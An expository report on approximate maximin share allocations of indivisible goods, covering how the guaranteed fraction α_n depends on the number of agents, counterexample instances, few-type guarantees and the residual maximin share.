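# Approximate maximin share allocations: how the guaranteed fraction depends on the number of agents

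## What is a maximin share, and how is its dependence on the number of agents measured?

Fair division is the branch of economics and computer science that studies how to share things among people, called agents, who value them differently. Some things, like land or money, can be divided into pieces of any size. Others, called indivisible goods, must go whole to one agent, like a house, a car or a seat in a course. The maximin share (MMS) is a standard of fairness for indivisible goods. An agent's maximin share is the most value she could guarantee herself by sorting all the goods into n bundles, where n is the number of agents, and then taking the bundle she values least. Sometimes no division gives every agent a full maximin share, so researchers ask what fraction of it they can guarantee to everyone and how that fraction changes with n.

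### The share itself

The older standard is the proportional share, which goes back to the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus's work on cake-cutting in the 1940s. With n agents, each should get at least 1/n of what the whole is worth to her. This can be impossible when goods are indivisible. If two agents want the same painting and there is nothing else to divide, each one's proportional share is half the painting's value to her, but one of them gets nothing. The same example shows that even a tenth of the proportional share can't be guaranteed.

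Budish (2011), in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, proposed the maximin share while looking for a way to assign course schedules to students without using money. A 2008 draft of the paper describes the share as the best bundle an agent could guarantee himself as the divider in divide-and-choose, if all the choosers were out to hurt him. In the draft's example, two agents can each take two of four objects: a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. A careful divider pairs the big diamond with the ugly rock and the small diamond with the pretty rock, so his maximin share is the small diamond and the pretty rock. If one agent chooses first and takes both diamonds, the other gets less than that share.

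The formal definition needs a way to put numbers on bundles. Each agent i has a valuation v_i that assigns a non-negative value to every bundle. Until a later section takes up other cases, valuations here are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of the values of the goods in it. The maximin share of agent i is then

$$\mathrm{MMS}_i = \max_{(B_1,\dots,B_n)} \; \min_{1 \le j \le n} v_i(B_j),$$

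where the maximum runs over all ways of dividing the whole set of goods into n bundles, some of them possibly empty. A division that reaches the maximum is an MMS partition for that agent. She may have several.

Suppose an agent values six goods at 7, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1, and there are three agents. The total is 24. She can make the bundles 7 + 1, 5 + 3 and 4 + 4, each worth 8, and no division can do better, because the worst of three bundles is never worth more than their average. So her MMS is 8. By the same reasoning, the MMS never exceeds the proportional share, but it can be well below it. If her values were 12, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, the total would still be 24 and the proportional share 8, but the best she could do would be to put the good worth 12 in one bundle and split the rest into two bundles worth 6 each. Her MMS would be 6. With the single painting, both agents have an MMS of zero,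 so any allocation satisfies it.

The MMS of a given agent also shrinks as the same goods have to serve more people. For the values 7, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1 it goes like this:

| Number of agents | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional share | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4.8 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Maximin share | 12 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

This shrinking is ordinary and has little to do with this report, which is about what fraction of their maximin shares, whatever their size, all agents can receive at the same time.

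Bouveret and Lemaître (2014), in *Characterizing Conflicts in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, use symmetry to argue that each agent is entitled to their MMS. If all the others had the same preferences as me, some allocation would give me my MMS and leave everyone else at least as well off as me, so there is no reason to give me less. The economist Hervé Moulin had earlier used the same thought experiment for divisible goods.

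Computing an agent's MMS is harder than the small examples suggest. Even with two agents, it includes as a special case the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of numbers splits into two parts with equal sums. However, Hsu (2025) notes in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* that a polynomial-time method can get as close to the MMS as one likes. The main question below is which allocations exist, whether or not anyone can find them quickly.

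### The fraction α_n

If all agents had the same valuation, one MMS partition would give everyone a full share. When valuations differ, the agents' MMS partitions can conflict, and with three or more agents some instances (an instance is a set of goods together with the agents' valuations) have no allocation that gives everyone a full share. A weaker requirement is an α-MMS allocation, for a number α between 0 and 1, which gives every agent i a bundle worth at least α · MMS_i to her.

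Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*, write the best fraction for n agents as

$$\alpha_n = \inf_{I} \; \max_{(A_1,\dots,A_n)} \; \min_{i} \; \frac{v_i(A_i)}{\mathrm{MMS}_i}.$$

For a given instance I, each allocation is scored by the fraction of her MMS that the worst-off agent receives, and the best allocation is the one with the highest score. α_n is the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of these best scores over all instances with n agents and any finite number of goods, so it depends on n alone. The definition uses an infimum instead of a minimum because there are infinitely many instances and a single worst one need not exist. It leaves out instances where some agent's MMS is zero, since an empty bundle already satisfies that agent.

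Bouveret and Lemaître have a small instance that shows the inner steps. Two agents, here Ann and Ben, value four goods as follows.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Ben | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Ann's MMS is 12, from the bundles {b, d} and {a, c}, worth 12 and 13. Ben's is 11, because one of his bundles must contain good a. If Ann gets {a, d} and Ben gets {b, c}, their bundles are worth 17 and 14 to them. Ann then has 17/12 of her MMS and Ben has 14/11 of his. The allocation's score is the smaller ratio, 14/11, or about 1.27, and no other allocation of these goods scores higher. Both agents can get more than their MMS here because they value the goods differently enough. But α_n can never exceed 1, because it must also hold when there are n goods and every agent values each at 1. Every agent's MMS is then 1, and no allocation gives everyone more than one good.

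Whoever divides the goods sees all the valuations before choosing the allocation, so α_n does not account for agents who lie about their values. α_n also describes the worst possible instance, so it is a poor guide to typical ones. Hsu recounts an experiment by Bouveret and Lemaître on 48,000 random instances with three to five agents and at most eleven goods, in which every instance had an allocation giving all agents their full MMS.

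The loss, 1 − α_n, is the fraction of the maximin share that a worst-case guarantee must give up. A lower bound on α_n is a fraction proved achievable in every instance with n agents, so its proof must cover all such instances. An upper bound is a fraction that no guarantee for n agents can exceed, and a single bad instance is enough to prove one.

Ezra and Garbuz also define α, the infimum of α_n over all n. This is the fraction that can be guaranteed without knowing the number of agents. The best proved lower bound on α is 7/9, though α_n for a particular n may be much higher. *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents* (Feige and Grinberg, 2026) and *(1 − ε)-MMS Allocations* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that α_n tends to 1 as n grows. Since α is below 1, α_n can be close to α for only finitely many n, so α equals α_n for some particular n.

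Nobody has shown that α_n is monotone in n. Feige and Grinberg list proved bounds that place α_3 between 11/12 and 39/40 and α_4 between 4/5 and 20/21. These ranges overlap, so it is open whether the guaranteed fraction is larger for three agents or for four.

A bad instance for n agents can become easier when we add one more agent and one more good that everybody values enormously, so this construction does not prove that α_n never rises. The original agents' MMS stays the same, because the new good fills one bundle and the old goods have to make up the other n. But whoever divides the goods can choose who gets the new one. Giving it to an agent whose preferences caused the conflict can leave n agents whose preferences are compatible.

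Because much about α_n is unsettled, "the ratio as n grows" could mean either α_n itself, which is a definite number for each n even if unknown, or the best bound proved for each n. Garg and Taki (2019) proved in *An Improved Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Shares* that a fraction of 3/4 + 1/(12n) is always achievable. This bound is 0.778 for three agents and 0.758 for ten, and it falls toward 0.75 as n grows. The true ratio α_n eventually rises, so the decline in the bound reflects the limits of the proof.

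People may also mean the guarantee of one particular method. *Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division* (Barman and Krishnamurthy, 2017) analyses a simple procedure that hands out goods one at a time, most valuable first, each to an agent whom nobody currently envies. When envy forms a circle, the agents on it pass their bundles along until the circle disappears. This guarantees each agent 2n/(3n − 1) of their MMS, which is 4/5 for two agents, 3/4 for three, and close to 2/3 for many. The 4/5 figure is a limit of the method, since two agents can always both have their full shares.

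### Two simplifications

Nearly every proof in this area starts by replacing the given instance with a more structured one that is at least as hard, so that a guarantee for structured instances carries over to all instances.

Each agent's values can be divided by her MMS, so that every MMS equals 1. This is allowed because α_n does not depend on how one agent's units compare with another's. Multiplying all of Ann's values by ten, for example, also multiplies her MMS by ten and leaves every ratio unchanged. After this rescaling, an agent's total may still be more than n. For the agent who valued her goods at 12, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, dividing by her MMS of 6 turns her bundles of 12, 6 and 6 into 2, 1 and 1, which total 4 with three agents. Lowering the value of the big good from 2 to 1 keeps her MMS at 1 and reduces her total to 3. Any bundle is worth at least as much to her under her true values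 as under the lowered ones, so an allocation that gives her α under the lowered values gives her at least α of her true MMS.

Lin and colleagues call the result a normalized instance, in which each agent can divide the goods into n bundles worth exactly 1 to her. Her total value is then n, so her proportional share is 1. Her MMS is also 1, so the indivisibility of the goods no longer lowers it below her proportional share. All the remaining difficulty comes from different agents dividing the goods into different bundles.

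The other replacement concerns order. In an ordered instance, all agents rank the single goods the same way, though they may put different numbers on them. Bouveret and Lemaître showed in the 2014 paper, and in its journal version of 2016, that it is enough to deal with ordered instances. To build one, write down each agent's values from largest to smallest and forget which good each value belonged to. For Ann and Ben this gives:

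| | 1st good | 2nd good | 3rd good | 4th good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Each agent's MMS is unchanged, since it depends only on the list of values and not on which good has which value. Suppose an allocation here gives Ann the 1st and 4th goods and Ben the 2nd and 3rd. Ann gets 10 + 2 = 12 and Ben gets 7 + 7 = 14, so both have their full MMS.

To convert this allocation back, we treat it as a picking order. Ann picks first and last, Ben picks second and third, and each takes their best remaining real good. Ann takes d, worth 10 to her. Ben takes b and c, worth 7 each to him. Ann then takes a, worth 7 to her. Her total is 17, compared with 12 in the ordered instance, because Ben preferred b and c to a, her second-favorite good.

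No agent loses value in this conversion. At turn j, only j − 1 goods have been taken, so at least one of the picker's j favourite goods remains. She therefore takes a good worth at least as much to her as her j-th best, which is the value she has for good j in the ordered instance. Over all her turns, she gets at least as much value as the ordered allocation gave her. For instance, in *Ordinal Maximin Share Approximation for Goods*, a 2021 paper that uses this conversion for a related guarantee, an agent with the first, fourth and fifth goods takes the first, fourth and fifth turns. Bouveret and Lemaître stated the result for full shares, and Barman and Krishnamurthy stated explicitly that the same proof works for any threshold, including α times the MMS.

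So α_n is the same whether the infimum is taken over all instances or only over ordered ones, and ordered instances are the hard case. In the example of Ann and Ben, the best allocation gives the worse-off agent 14/11 of their MMS before ordering and exactly their MMS afterward. Ordering also made proportional shares harder to achieve in random instances. Bouveret and Lemaître drew 1,000 instances with four agents and five goods, and 945 had an allocation giving everyone a proportional share. After they ordered the same instances, 159 did.

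The two replacements can be combined if the scaling comes first. Lowering an agent's values can break a common ranking, but sorting them afterwards changes neither her total nor her MMS. The conversion by turns relies on additivity, because it compares bundles one good at a time and then adds the results.

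## How much can two, three or four agents be guaranteed?

### Two agents

Two agents can always both get their full maximin shares, so α_2 = 1. They can do this by cut and choose, in which one agent cuts the goods into two bundles that form an MMS partition for her, the other takes the bundle he prefers, and the cutter keeps the other bundle. In the earlier example with four goods, Ann cuts {b, d} and {a, c}, which are worth 12 and 13 to her. Ben values them at 14 and 11, so he takes {b, d}, and Ann gets 13, one more than her MMS.

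The cutter gets at least her MMS because both bundles are worth at least that much to her. The chooser also gets at least his MMS, because the better of the two bundles is worth at least half of his total value and his MMS is never more than half.

*A tight negative example for MMS fair allocations* (Feige, Sapir and Tauber, 2021) notes that the same reasoning works for any number of agents if all but one have the same valuation. One of the agents who share a valuation divides the items into bundles, the agent with the different valuation takes the bundle she likes best, and the rest accept any of the others. So three agents can fail to get their full shares only if they have three different valuations. With four agents, two valuations can be enough for a failure, but only if two agents hold each.

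Because exact maximin shares (MMS) are hard to compute, a fast version of cut and choose falls slightly short of them. It also favors the chooser, who gets at least half of his total value, while the cutter may get only her MMS. *Near-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Few Agents* (2026) gives a fast randomized method for two agents that brings each as close to her MMS as desired. Before the lottery, neither agent prefers the other's prospects to her own.

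### Where the argument breaks for three agents

Suppose Ann cuts the goods into three bundles that are all acceptable to her, and Ben and Carol choose first. Ben and Carol each accept at least one bundle, because the best of three is worth at least a third of the total to them. If they can take different bundles, Ann takes the third and everyone gets a full share. This fails only when Ben and Carol each accept just one bundle and it is the same one.

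One fix is to give Ann a bundle that Ben and Carol both reject and let those two divide the rest by cut and choose, but this can leave Ben with less than his MMS. Ben and Carol each value the rejected bundle at less than their MMS, so they each value the remaining goods at more than twice their MMS. If Ben cuts, Carol can choose a bundle worth more than her MMS. If the remaining goods were a cake, Ben could cut it into two pieces that are each worth his MMS, but there may be no way to do this with indivisible goods.

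Hsu (2022), in *An Improved Lower Bound for Maximin Share Allocations of Goods*, lists conditions under which three agents escape this conflict:

- One agent accepts two bundles of another agent's MMS partition. The third agent then chooses first, and the cutter takes the last bundle.
- Two agents have MMS partitions with a bundle in common. Ben then accepts the common bundle in Ann's partition. The goods outside it are worth at least two shares to him, so he also accepts one of Ann's other two bundles.
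- One of Ann's bundles doesn't overlap with one of Ben's, and Ann values that bundle of Ben's at no more than another bundle of her own. These two bundles and the leftover goods then make a new division, in which Ann accepts two bundles and Ben accepts two, so Carol can choose first.

In any instance where three agents can't all get their full shares, none of these can occur, which mostly means that the three MMS partitions must cut across one another.

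### The nine-good instance

Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang found the first instance in which no allocation gives every agent their MMS, with three agents and twelve goods. Feige and colleagues put the loss at about one millionth of the MMS, or about one thousandth after tuning the numbers. Their own instance has nine goods and a loss of 1/40.

The nine goods sit in a three-by-three grid, and the agents are R (for row), C (for column) and U (for unbalanced). Their values are:

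$$
v_R=\begin{pmatrix}1&16&23\\26&4&10\\12&19&9\end{pmatrix},\quad
v_C=\begin{pmatrix}1&16&22\\26&4&9\\13&20&9\end{pmatrix},\quad
v_U=\begin{pmatrix}1&15&23\\25&4&10\\13&20&9\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Each agent values the nine goods at 120 in total and can split them into three bundles worth 40 each, so every agent's MMS is 40. R's bundles are the three rows, and C's are the three columns. U's bundles are the top middle and middle left goods (15 + 25), the diagonal of top right, center and bottom left (23 + 4 + 13), and the other four goods (1 + 10 + 20 + 9).

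The three valuations are nearly identical. No good differs by more than 1 between any two agents, and all three agents rank the goods in the same order, so this is already an ordered instance. But those small differences decide which bundles each agent accepts:

| | Three rows | Three columns | Pair, diagonal, quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40, 40, 40 | 39, 39, 42 | 42, 39, 39 |
| C | 39, 39, 42 | 40, 40, 40 | 42, 39, 39 |
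| U | 39, 39, 42 | 39, 39, 42 | 40, 40, 40 |

Whichever agent cuts, the other two accept the same single bundle and reject the rest. Letting the cutter take a bundle and re-dividing the remaining goods between the other two fails too. If R cuts and takes the top row, the other six goods are worth 26, 4, 9, 13, 20 and 9 to C. They total 81, which is more than two full shares of 40, but no subset adds up to 40 or 41. The most even split is 39 and 42, so one bundle is always worth less than her share.

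The instance also avoids Hsu's third condition. Any two bundles from different agents' partitions overlap, except that the pair shares no items with the bottom row or the right-hand column. R and C each value the pair at 42, more than any of their own bundles, and U values the bottom row and the right-hand column at 42 each.

This only rules out the allocations that use somebody's MMS partition. To rule out the rest, Feige and colleagues give each good the highest value that any of the three agents puts on it:

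$$
\begin{pmatrix}1&16&23\\26&4&10\\13&20&9\end{pmatrix}
$$

These values add up to 122. If every agent received at least 40 by her own values, every bundle would also be worth at least 40 by these higher values, so no bundle could be worth more than 42. Very few divisions keep every bundle between 40 and 42.

Suppose some bundle has only two goods. The only two goods with a sum between 40 and 42 are 26 and 16, which are U's pair, worth 42. The other two bundles must then be worth exactly 40 each. The bundle with the 23 needs 17 more, and only 4 + 13 gives that. This is U's partition, which fails because R and C both accept only the pair.

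If no bundle has two goods, each has three. The bundle with the 9 then needs two more goods worth between 31 and 33 together, which must be 23 + 10 (the right-hand column) or 13 + 20 (the bottom row). Either way that bundle is worth 42, so the other two must be worth 40 each. The 26 therefore needs 14 more, from 4 + 10 or from 1 + 13. If the 9 is with the rest of the bottom row, the 13 is taken, so the 26 goes with 4 and 10 and the division is into rows. If the 9 is with the rest of the right-hand column, the 10 is taken, so the 26 goes with 1 and 13 and the division is into columns. Both divisions fail as before. All values are whole numbers, so in every allocation some agent gets at most 39 of her 40, and α_3 is at most 39/40.

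With nine goods, the loss for three agents is never more than 1/40. Feige and colleagues showed this by sorting all such instances into finitely many classes and solving a linear program for each. With fewer goods, three agents can always get their full shares. Hsu also found a nine-good instance, with MMS values of 52, 53 and 44, while searching for partitions that avoid his conditions. Its partitions have the same shape, with two agents dividing the goods into three bundles of three and the other into bundles of two, three and four. These results don't rule out a larger loss with ten or more goods.

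### What three agents can count on

*Approximation Algorithms for Computing Maximin Share Allocations* (Amanatidis, Markakis and colleagues, 2015) proved that three agents can always each get at least 7/8 of their MMS. The proof shows that the obvious repair works if each agent's target is lowered by an eighth. It rescales the values so that every MMS is 1, and an agent accepts a bundle if it is worth at least 7/8 to her.

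If some agent accepts a single good, she gets it and leaves. The other two divide the remaining goods by cut and choose. Their maximin shares do not fall, because the good belonged to only one bundle of each remaining agent's MMS partition, and the other two bundles remain intact.

If nobody accepts a single good, Ann cuts the goods into an MMS partition with bundles A₁, A₂ and A₃. If Ben and Carol accept different bundles, they take those and Ann takes the third. Otherwise both accept only the same bundle, say A₁. Ann can then take either A₂ or A₃, and the proof depends on this choice. Ben divides the remaining goods in two for each option and uses whichever division is better for him. Carol then picks the half she prefers, which is enough for her because the remaining goods are worth more than 17/8 to her.

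To show that Ben gets at least 7/8, the proof considers how the goods of A₃ are distributed across the three bundles of his own MMS partition. If one bundle contains at most 1/8 worth of them, Ann takes A₃. That bundle then keeps at least 7/8, and the other two, merged, keep at least 2 − 7/8 = 9/8. Otherwise, the partition splits A₃ into three pieces, each worth more than 1/8 to Ben. Ann takes A₂, and Ben divides A₁ as evenly as he can and uses the pieces of A₃ to level the two halves. A short case check shows that he can always bring both halves up to at least 7/8 this way.

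A 2019 analysis of the same approach reached 8/9. Feige and Norkin (2022), in *Improved maximin fair allocation of indivisible items to three agents*, then used a computer to find that its exact guarantee is 9/10, which two analyses by hand had missed. They also gave a better method, which guarantees 11/12.

Their method overlays the MMS partitions of two of the agents, R and C. Each good lies in one of R's bundles and one of C's, so the overlay sorts the goods into nine pieces (some perhaps empty), which form a grid with R's bundles as rows and C's as columns. The method keeps each piece whole, tries all 3⁹ = 19,683 ways of giving the pieces to the three agents, and chooses the best one.

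To find out how bad the best allocation can be, Feige and Norkin set up an optimization problem whose unknowns are a number z and the 27 values that the three agents put on the nine pieces. R and C each have an MMS of z + 1, and U, the third agent, has a proportional share of z + 1. Every allocation must leave at least one agent with z or less. The solver looks for the smallest z for which such values exist. The "at least one" condition needs variables that are either 0 or 1, which makes the problem much harder than an ordinary linear program, and Feige and Norkin had to trim it before an online solver could handle it. The smallest z is 11, so the guarantee is 11/12.

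The method also guarantees any one agent, named in advance, her full proportional share, while the other two get at least 11/12 of their MMS. For this stronger guarantee, 11/12 is the best possible. Feige and Norkin give an instance where R and C have an MMS of 12, U has a proportional share of 12, and every allocation leaves someone with 11 or less. But the same instance has an allocation that gives everyone a full MMS, because U's MMS there is only 11. So 11/12 is the best bound one can prove while ignoring U's partition, and α_3 may well be higher, as Feige and Norkin conjecture.

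### Four agents

As the example of the enormous extra good showed, a bad instance for three agents need not give one for four. Until 2026 the best upper bound for four agents was the 255/256 that follows from a construction by Feige and colleagues for larger groups. Ezra and Garbuz lowered it to 20/21 with an instance that has eleven goods and only two valuations. Agents 1 and 2 share one valuation and agents 3 and 4 share the other:

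| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 1 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 18 |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 1 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 |

Both rows add up to 84, so no agent's MMS can be more than 84/4 = 21. Agents 1 and 2 reach 21 with these bundles:

- {a, b, c}: 1 + 17 + 3
- {d, e, f}: 10 + 1 + 10
- {g, h, i}: 7 + 7 + 7
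- {j, k}: 3 + 18

Agents 3 and 4 reach it with a different set:

- {d, g, j}: 10 + 6 + 5
- {a, e, k}: 1 + 1 + 19
- {b, h}: 14 + 7
- {c, f, i}: 5 + 9 + 7

The conflict works as it did for three agents. Agents 3 and 4 value the bundles in the first list at 20, 20, 20 and 24, so both accept only {j, k}. Agents 1 and 2 value those in the second list at 20, 20, 24 and 20, so both accept only {b, h}. Each list gives two agents a full share, but the other two need the same bundle.

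For all other allocations, Ezra and Garbuz rely on a computer. Each of the eleven goods can go to any of four agents, which gives 4¹¹ = 4,194,304 allocations. A program of about twenty lines finds the smallest of the four agents' totals in each allocation and keeps the largest of these minimums, which is 20. So every allocation gives some agent at most 20 of her maximin share of 21, and α_4 is at most 20/21. The first list shows that 20 is possible, if agents 1 and 2 take {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} and agents 3 and 4 take {g, h, i} and {j, k}. The check doesn't show that this instance is the worst one for four agents.

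The gap is much larger for four agents. Procaccia and Wang's general method gave a lower bound of 3/4, according to Garg and Taki. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* (Ghodsi, Haji Aghayi and colleagues, 2017) raised this to 4/5, which is still the best known.

Proofs of this kind first remove the easy instances. If an agent values a single good at 4/5 of her MMS or more, she can take it and leave, and the other three can then be guaranteed 11/12 of theirs. An agent can also leave with a pair of goods that she values at 4/5 of her MMS or more, as long as nobody else values the pair above their own MMS. Suppose Carol's MMS is 1 and she values the pair at 1 or less. If someone else takes it, Carol can merge the two bundles the goods came from, and what remains of them is worth at least 2 − 1 = 1 to her, so her MMS does not fall. In the hard instances that remain, no agent values any good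 at 4/5 of her MMS or more, and whenever one agent would accept a pair, some other agent values that pair above her own MMS.

These bounds leave the following ranges:

| Agents | Proved achievable | Proved impossible to exceed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 11/12 ≈ 0.917 | 39/40 = 0.975 | between 1/40 and 1/12 |
| 4 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 20/21 ≈ 0.952 | between 1/21 and 1/5 |

The range for four agents is more than two and a half times as wide as the range for three. This is probably partly because the proofs get much harder, as the methods that work for three agents quickly become more complex when agents are added.

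One such tool is a case analysis of which agents accept which bundles. When one of three agents cuts, the only bad case is that the other two accept the same single bundle. When one of four agents cuts, two of the others may accept only the same bundle while the third accepts a different one, all three may accept only the same bundle, or the three may accept only two bundles between them. Each case leaves a different group of agents with different goods to divide, and when three agents remain, the next cut can lead to a new conflict. The proof has to limit the loss in every branch.

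The computer method's optimization problem grows even faster. The method could in principle find α_3 exactly by overlaying all three MMS partitions instead of two. But that would give 27 pieces instead of nine, and the problem would need about 400 million zero-or-one variables and a condition for each of the 3²⁷ (roughly 7.6 trillion) ways of handing out the pieces. Feige and Norkin consider this too large to solve in practice. With four agents there would be 256 pieces.

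Their argument still shows that, for any n, there is a worst instance with at most nⁿ goods. The overlay has at most nⁿ pieces, and treating each piece as a single good gives an instance at least as hard as the original. The infimum in the definition of α_n is therefore a minimum. Feige and Norkin also show that α_n is always rational. For three agents, the worst instance might need as many as 27 goods, and the nine-good search covers only a small part of that range.

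Four is the largest number of agents for which *Improved MMS Approximations for Few Agent Types* (Garg and Shahkar, 2025) lists a separate guarantee. For five agents, the best known guarantee is the one that holds for every n, currently 7/9.

### Few types of agent

Garg and Shahkar get better guarantees by limiting the number of different valuations instead of the number of agents. Agents with the same valuation are of the same type. In a co-working space, for example, the types might be freelancers, startups and larger companies. With one type, every agent can get their full maximin share. With two types, Garg and Shahkar prove that every agent can get at least 4/5 of it. Both results hold for any number of agents.

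The proof starts from an MMS partition of the larger type. After the easy reductions, it moves goods between the bundles until each has exactly one of the n most valuable goods. This can lower a bundle's value, but never below 4/5 for the larger type, so agents of that type accept any bundle. The agents of the smaller type then decide which bundles the larger type gets. If they accept enough bundles for one each, they take those, and the larger type takes the rest.

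If there are too few such bundles, the agents of the larger type take bundles that the smaller type rejects, each worth less than 4/5 to the smaller type. Let T₁ be the number of agents of the larger type and T₂ the number of the smaller, and normalize the values as before, so that every total is n. What remains is then worth more than

$$
n-\tfrac45T_1 \;=\; T_2+\tfrac15T_1 \;\ge\; \tfrac65\,T_2
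$$

to the smaller type, where the last step holds because T₁ is at least T₂. That is more than 6/5 of a full share for each remaining agent. The surplus is useful because the next step, which builds new bundles by adding goods until someone accepts, wastes some value whenever the last good overshoots. It also shows why the proof starts from the larger type's partition: the more agents leave with bundles that the others reject, the more remains for everyone else.

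With three types, the two smaller types may disagree about which bundles to give up. Garg and Shahkar sort the bundles into four classes (acceptable to both smaller types, only the first, only the second, or neither) and compare the number in each class with the number of agents of each type. They reach 16/21, or about 0.762. That was better than any general guarantee in March 2025, but the general guarantee is now 7/9, which is higher. A fourth type would double the number of classes to eight, and they stopped at three because the case analysis becomes so intricate.

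For groups of any size with two types of agent, the largest fraction that can be guaranteed to everyone is still only known to lie between 4/5 and 20/21. The upper bound holds because the eleven-good instance of Ezra and Garbuz has only two types. The range is the same for four agents with any valuations.

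## Why does the residual maximin share promise less as agents are added?

With three agents, a conflict arises when one agent divides the goods into bundles and the other two accept only the same one. The lone divider procedure resolves such conflicts for any number of agents by letting some agents leave with bundles that the others reject, then starting again with the remaining agents and goods. This only works if each agent aims for less than her MMS. The residual maximin share (RMMS) is the highest target for which the procedure always works. With additive values, it can be as low as 3/4 of the MMS for three agents, and the worst case falls toward 2/3 as the number of agents grows.

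### The lone divider

Each agent has a threshold and accepts any bundle worth at least that much to her. The procedure then runs in rounds:

1. One of the remaining agents, the divider, cuts the remaining goods into as many bundles as there are remaining agents. Each bundle must be worth at least her threshold to her.
2. Every remaining agent marks the bundles she accepts. The divider accepts them all.
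3. If everyone can take a different bundle that she accepts, they do so and the procedure ends.
4. Otherwise, some agents take bundles they accept and leave. The procedure picks them so that nobody who stays accepts any of the bundles that left.
5. The other bundles go back into the pile, and one of the agents who stayed cuts next.

Step 4 is always possible by Hall's theorem, a classic result on matchings. If the agents can't all take different acceptable bundles, then some group of bundles outnumbers the agents who accept at least one bundle in it. If the smallest such group has r bundles, then exactly r − 1 agents accept something in it, and each of them can take a different bundle from the group because no smaller group has this shortage. These agents leave, and everyone else rejects the whole group. The divider accepts every bundle, so she always leaves, and there are at most n rounds.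 When Ben and Carol both accept only Ann's bundle A₁, the group is {A₂, A₃}. Only Ann accepts either of these, so she takes one and leaves.

Step 1 is the weak point, because the first divider can use her MMS partition but later dividers have to work with what is left. After k agents have gone, the next divider needs n − k bundles that she accepts. She is guaranteed only that she rejected every bundle that left, because otherwise its owner could not have left with it. So the procedure needs thresholds low enough that, whichever k bundles leave, an agent who values each of them at less than her threshold can still cut the rest into n − k bundles worth at least her threshold to her.

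### The highest safe threshold

*The Residual Maximin Share* (Feige, 2025) defines a share based on this requirement. For a given agent, call a threshold t safe if it has the property above for every k from 0 to n − 1 and every choice of k disjoint bundles worth less than t each to her. Her residual maximin share (RMMS) is the largest safe t. The case k = 0 requires that she can divide all the goods into n bundles worth at least t each to her, so the RMMS is never more than the MMS. Like the MMS, it depends only on n and her valuation.

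There is also a formula for it. Qin (2026), in *Residual Maximin Share*, proves that

$$\mathrm{RMMS} = \min_{B_1,\dots,B_k} \; \max\Big\{\, \max_{r} v(B_r),\; \mathrm{MMS}_{n-k}(\text{remaining goods}) \Big\},$$

where the outer minimum runs over all ways of removing fewer than n disjoint bundles, and MMS with the subscript n − k is her maximin share when only n − k agents divide what remains. Consider a threshold higher than both numbers inside the braces. She rejects every removed bundle, so they could all leave, and then she can't cut the rest well enough. So a single harmful removal is enough to put a ceiling on the RMMS.

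If each agent uses her RMMS as her threshold, step 1 never fails and everybody gets at least her RMMS. The argument only compares bundles with thresholds and never adds up values, so it works for any monotone valuation, meaning one where an extra good never makes a bundle worse. Akrami, Feige and colleagues (2026) use this in *The Power of Share-Based Notions in Proving Envy-Based Fairness Guarantees* to explain why several older proofs of the lone-divider type succeed.

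For some valuations, the RMMS is 0 even though the MMS is positive. Suppose two agents divide two pairs of shoes in different colors, and each agent values a bundle at 1 if it contains a matching pair and at 0 otherwise. The MMS is 1. But if one agent leaves with both left shoes, which the other values at 0, the remaining right shoes are also worth 0 to the other agent. No positive threshold can be guaranteed, so the RMMS is 0. We need to assume more about the valuations for the RMMS to guarantee a useful fraction of the MMS.

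Akrami and colleagues give other reasons to study the RMMS. One is that an agent who cares only about the least value she might end up with can't raise it by misreporting her valuation. Whether a threshold is safe depends only on which bundles it makes acceptable, so the acceptable bundles must pass the same test whatever she reports. The RMMS already makes the worst acceptable bundle as good as the test allows, so any false report makes some bundle acceptable that is truly worth no more to her than her RMMS.

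The procedure can also limit envy. Before anyone takes a bundle, it trims each one to a smallest part that some remaining agent accepts. If an agent who left earlier prefers an even smaller part to what she has, she swaps, and her old goods return to the pile. No remaining agent would accept the part she takes, because the bundle had already been trimmed as far as any of them would accept, so they can still be guaranteed their thresholds. Once everyone has a bundle, the procedure gives out the unallocated goods one at a time to agents whom nobody envies. In the final allocation, each agent has at least her RMMS, and removing some single good from another agent's bundle eliminates any envy toward it.

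### Additive values: from 3/4 toward 2/3

For additive values, write d for the largest odd number that is at most n. Then the RMMS is always at least

$$\frac{2d}{3d-1}$$

of the MMS. Qin proved that this fraction is exact, so for every n some valuation has an RMMS that low. With two agents the ratio is 1, as cut and choose would suggest. With three or four it is 3/4, with five or six 5/7, and with seven or eight 7/10.

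Qin's example for three agents has six goods, worth 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 to Ben. His MMS is 4, from three bundles of 3 + 1. Suppose his threshold is above 3 and another agent leaves with the three small goods, a bundle Ben rejects because it is worth only 3 to him. Two agents remain, with three goods worth 3 each to Ben. However he divides them into two bundles, one has at most one good and is worth at most 3. So no threshold above 3 can be guaranteed.

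A threshold of exactly 3 is safe because a bundle that Ben values at less than 3 can't contain a large good. All three large goods therefore remain whenever he has to divide the goods, and there are never more than three agents left. His RMMS is 3, and 3/4 is the worst possible ratio for three agents.

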